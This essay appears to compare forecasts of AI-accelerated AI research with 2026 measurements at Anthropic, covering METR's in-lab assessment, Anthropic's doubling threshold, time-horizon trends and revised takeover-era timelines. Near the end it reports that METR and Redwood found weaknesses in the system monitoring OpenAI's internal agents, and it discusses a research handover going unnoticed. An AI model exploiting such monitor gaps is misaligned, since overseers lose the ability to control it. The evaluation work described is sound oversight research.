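A company could reach 80% without going any faster if its engineers spent as long instructing and checking the AI as they used to spend typing. At Anthropic, the typical engineer did add eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Some of the extra code also went into jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more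 than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge guessed that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Anthropic probably wouldn't have given an engineer four years for this, so the fixes made its service more reliable but didn't free up four years for research.

In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with a new model, Mythos Preview, as they would have with no AI. The company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* was more doubtful.

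Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, instead started from the eightfold increase in code. If the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, every economic model Kwa tried implies that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree. The assumption about quality is also generous, because many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code until late 2025 and only about as good by mid-2026.

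Developers often overestimate how much AI helps them, so there is good reason to distrust their estimates of their own speed. METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower in early 2025. It began a larger experiment that August, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported that the results were unreliable because a growing number of developers refused to take part, not wanting to do any of their work without AI. The experiment probably missed the people who gained most from AI, so the measured speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times was probably too low.

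In November 2026 METR tried a design in which nobody has to give up AI. For METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), the researchers randomly gave participants either Opus 4.6, a Claude model from early in the year, or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight:

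8 ÷ 4.4 ≈ 1.8

The pilot compared two models on one task, so it can't show how much faster either group worked than people without AI. It does suggest that the gain from AI was still growing quickly in 2026, at least where results can be timed.

### Experiments and judgment

Claude is also very good at running experiments once someone has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI and asks it to make the program as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The multiples depend on how inefficient the original program is, but the comparison with people on the same task is fair.

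A more ambitious trial concerned an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the performance gap closed between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed 23% of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing.

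In the vignette's 2025, AI's ideas about alignment are almost all worthless. These agents did well on an alignment problem, but people had chosen the problem and set the score the agents had to raise. The solution also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. The trial is good evidence that AI can search for answers, but much weaker evidence that it can choose a worthwhile question.

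Anthropic tested more directly how well Claude chooses the next step in research. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions when the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared Claude's choice with the researcher's. It preferred Mythos Preview's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' choices only about 20% of the time. Claude may therefore be useful for catching researchers' mistakes well before anyone should put it in charge of research.

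Anthropic says people still have an advantage in choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends. People also still review code, but Claude now writes it faster than they can read it. Anthropic has added an automated Claude reviewer, which would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website.

In September Anthropic began to report how much of its AI research and development Claude leads. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of this work AI performs, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported the first result. The 26% share is much smaller than 80% because an engineer who decides what to build and has Claude write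 all of it is still leading.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR tried to measure whether Anthropic's models were improving faster because of AI's work there. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

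Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work in detail. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had evaluators inside Anthropic who together worked the hours of two or three full-time employees. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic before or during this period and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

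The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a statistical range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3.

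The result also depends on models the public can't use. Anthropic's unreleased models make it hard to defend the view that there was one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could see it that way. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

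METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon do so.

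Outsiders can't check the 80%. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR disclosed that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that it could speed up other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might hold research back. Halfway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it splits computing power between making models more capable and making them safer.

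METR's access was also limited. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) noted that it did not include unrestricted use of Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. The finding that nothing obvious would prevent further acceleration over the next year therefore rests mostly on METR's word. METR had little to gain by exaggerating, and it was willing to criticise the redactions even though it could lose future access by doing so. Its estimate deserves considerable weight as expert judgment, but it is not a published result that others can reproduce.

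### What a doubling requires

If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more, for reasons Cotra (2026) explained in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra had joined METR by then but did not work on the assessment.

AI at Anthropic speeds up work on algorithms but not the growth of computing power, so algorithms would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumed that the two matter equally:

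pace of algorithmic progress = √(labour × computing power)

If computing power grows no faster than before, tripling this pace takes nine times as much labour. Cotra put the requirement at four to nine times, to allow for uncertainty in the first step. Several months of faster research also use up the easier ideas, so Cotra raised the estimate to about ten times. Cotra compared this to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes in the outside world.

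Anthropic's staff informally reported a productivity gain of about 12 times by then. This fits well, but it is weak support because self-reports tend to be too high and estimates of the gain needed to double progress vary widely. Redwood Research guessed that a fivefold speed-up of labour would be enough. Anthropic had earlier estimated that it would take about ten times the gain it was then observing, or roughly 40 times. Nobody can therefore reliably work out the research speed-up from a survey of how productive people feel.

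### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises the rule, the company meets it when overall progress is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Automation must also be a plausible cause.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the confidential version was less certain, with a central estimate just below two and a remark that the company might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little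 risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

In early November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in the filing that US companies must make before selling shares to the public. On 10 November, it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It cited its overall pace and the progress it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones.

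The policy allows this, since expecting a doubling is enough. The company was therefore admitting that it expected a doubling, which is weaker evidence than METR's that one had already happened. Cotra read METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic had already passed the threshold. The company's caution may be reasonable, given that METR's range started at 1.3, but investors and the public cannot tell, because the data that would settle the matter were redacted.

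### Longer tasks, weaker judgment

On 20 November METR also reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), that the time horizons of publicly available models were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best of these models succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. METR's new test tasks were longer and harder than its old ones, and most of the progress was on software tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

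The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates METR's figures to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 if the people who set the times were unusually fast or slow.

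METR also included tasks that need judgment, since these matter most for a research handover. In one, models designed new AI tests, which is part of a developer's research, and METR's staff scored them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays MIT Technology Review's report that the staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

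This agrees with Anthropic's own results. AI does best when someone has defined success in advance, whether the job takes an hour or several days, but it is still poor at deciding what counts as success. Models are also improving at tasks that are hard to score, so this weakness may not last.

### How AI 2027's authors graded themselves

In February 2026, AI Futures Project compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with events. Progress on quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted. The scenario predicted that the best model would score 85% on a standard test of fixing software bugs by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, above the predicted $18 billion. Most of the qualitative predictions were on track, except that the leading American companies were within about two months of each other, not the predicted three to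 nine.

The research speed-up was behind schedule. The group had lowered its estimate of the early-2025 speed-up, so its new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its old one for the start. AI was helping a lot with coding but less with the rest of the research. At 65% of the scenario's pace, its 2027 takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

In July, AI Futures Project raised the 65% grade to about 75%, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave a range of 70% to 90%. Kokotajlo's median estimate then was that AI doubled coding speed, which would mean a much smaller gain for research as a whole.

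Three months later the group concluded that events had overtaken the scenario. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from METR's assessment that AI alone was making Anthropic's overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, the arithmetic gives roughly that:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.7

In August, even Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish forecaster, had given such a figure less than a 4% chance for November. The group now estimated that the real speed-up was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. All its forecasters thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. Previously, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of one arriving before 2029.

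The five-month lag is uncertain. In AI 2027, research on algorithms goes 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026 and three times as fast in January 2027. The scenario's other figures imply that algorithms supply about half of all progress. If so, an overall speed-up of 1.7 means algorithms are improving about 2.4 times as fast. The scenario reaches that level around the turn of the year, so by this rougher conversion it was only a month or two behind events.

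Time horizons suggest a slower pace. In a typical simulation that matched AI 2027's dates, models could complete tasks of about 120 hours, or three working weeks, with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. METR measured 27 hours at only 50% reliability, and if that is too low by a factor of 2.3, the true figure is still only about 62 hours. The tasks differ and developers have stronger models than the public does, but the gap is large. The claim that reality is ahead of AI 2027 therefore depends heavily on one assessment of one company.

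Lifland and colleagues checked their new forecast in several ways. Extending the trend in Anthropic's automation figures gave a date of late 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher, and extending the trend in its staff's reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because most of the methods use either Anthropic's data or METR's estimate from it. The group published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

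Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took the assessment as strong evidence that AI would fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought. It shifted his view less on whether progress would then keep accelerating. A doubling from extra AI labour rules out the view that a shortage of computing power blocks any large gain, but the shortage could still become a serious obstacle later.

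### The two stories and the record

| | The vignette's 2026 | AI 2027's account of late 2026 | The record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Assistants can presumably write code, but no developer is shown using them | Agent-1 solves well-specified problems fast and needs people to split up longer jobs | Claude writes over 80% of Anthropic's new code, and agents work for hours without help |
| Research ideas | None mentioned, and those of 2025 are nearly all worthless | People supply them | People supply most of them; AI does well when someone has defined the problem |
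| Running experiments | Not mentioned, and human experts do it in 2025 | Agent-1 helps, and its successor is almost as good as the best experts in January | AI matches or beats skilled people once someone has set the goal |
| Research speed-up | None mentioned | 1.9 for algorithms | About 1.7 for overall progress at Anthropic, very uncertain |
| Who directs the work | People | People, who manage AI like a scatterbrained employee | People, though Claude leads 26% of the work at Anthropic |

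AI 2027 is much closer to the record than "What 2026 Looks Like" in every row except the last, where the two stories agree. This is partly because it was written in 2025, when coding agents had already appeared and December 2026 was less than two years away. It described AI as an employee who needs careful management, which fitted early 2026 better than late 2026, when engineers could give Claude a vague problem and let it find the method.

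The vignette's most serious omission is the speed-up. A 10% gain would have been too small to show in a story with one entry a year, but the real gain was probably larger. Lifland and colleagues use a speed-up of 1.2 for May 2026 in one of their calculations. If that rose steadily to 1.7 in November, Anthropic made nearly nine months of progress in six.

Anthropic had reached the third of the four degrees of involvement, in which agents do most of the coding while people choose the tasks and check the results. Some of its work had gone further. Agents had designed whole series of experiments, and Claude led about a quarter of the research and development. In a research handover, AI would do nearly all of the research and development, including the most important parts of training a model, which METR found AI could not yet do alone.

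There is no public evidence of a handover at any other developer either, but outsiders know less about them. OpenAI also uses AI agents internally. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that monitored those agents and found weaknesses in it, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its live systems, but METR has not confirmed this.

In AI 2027, the public learns of the handover late because OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself. Anthropic plans to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company for long enough to track its measurements, with access similar to its own risk staff's. The evaluators would be well placed to notice a handover, although METR's experience suggests they might not be free to describe the evidence.
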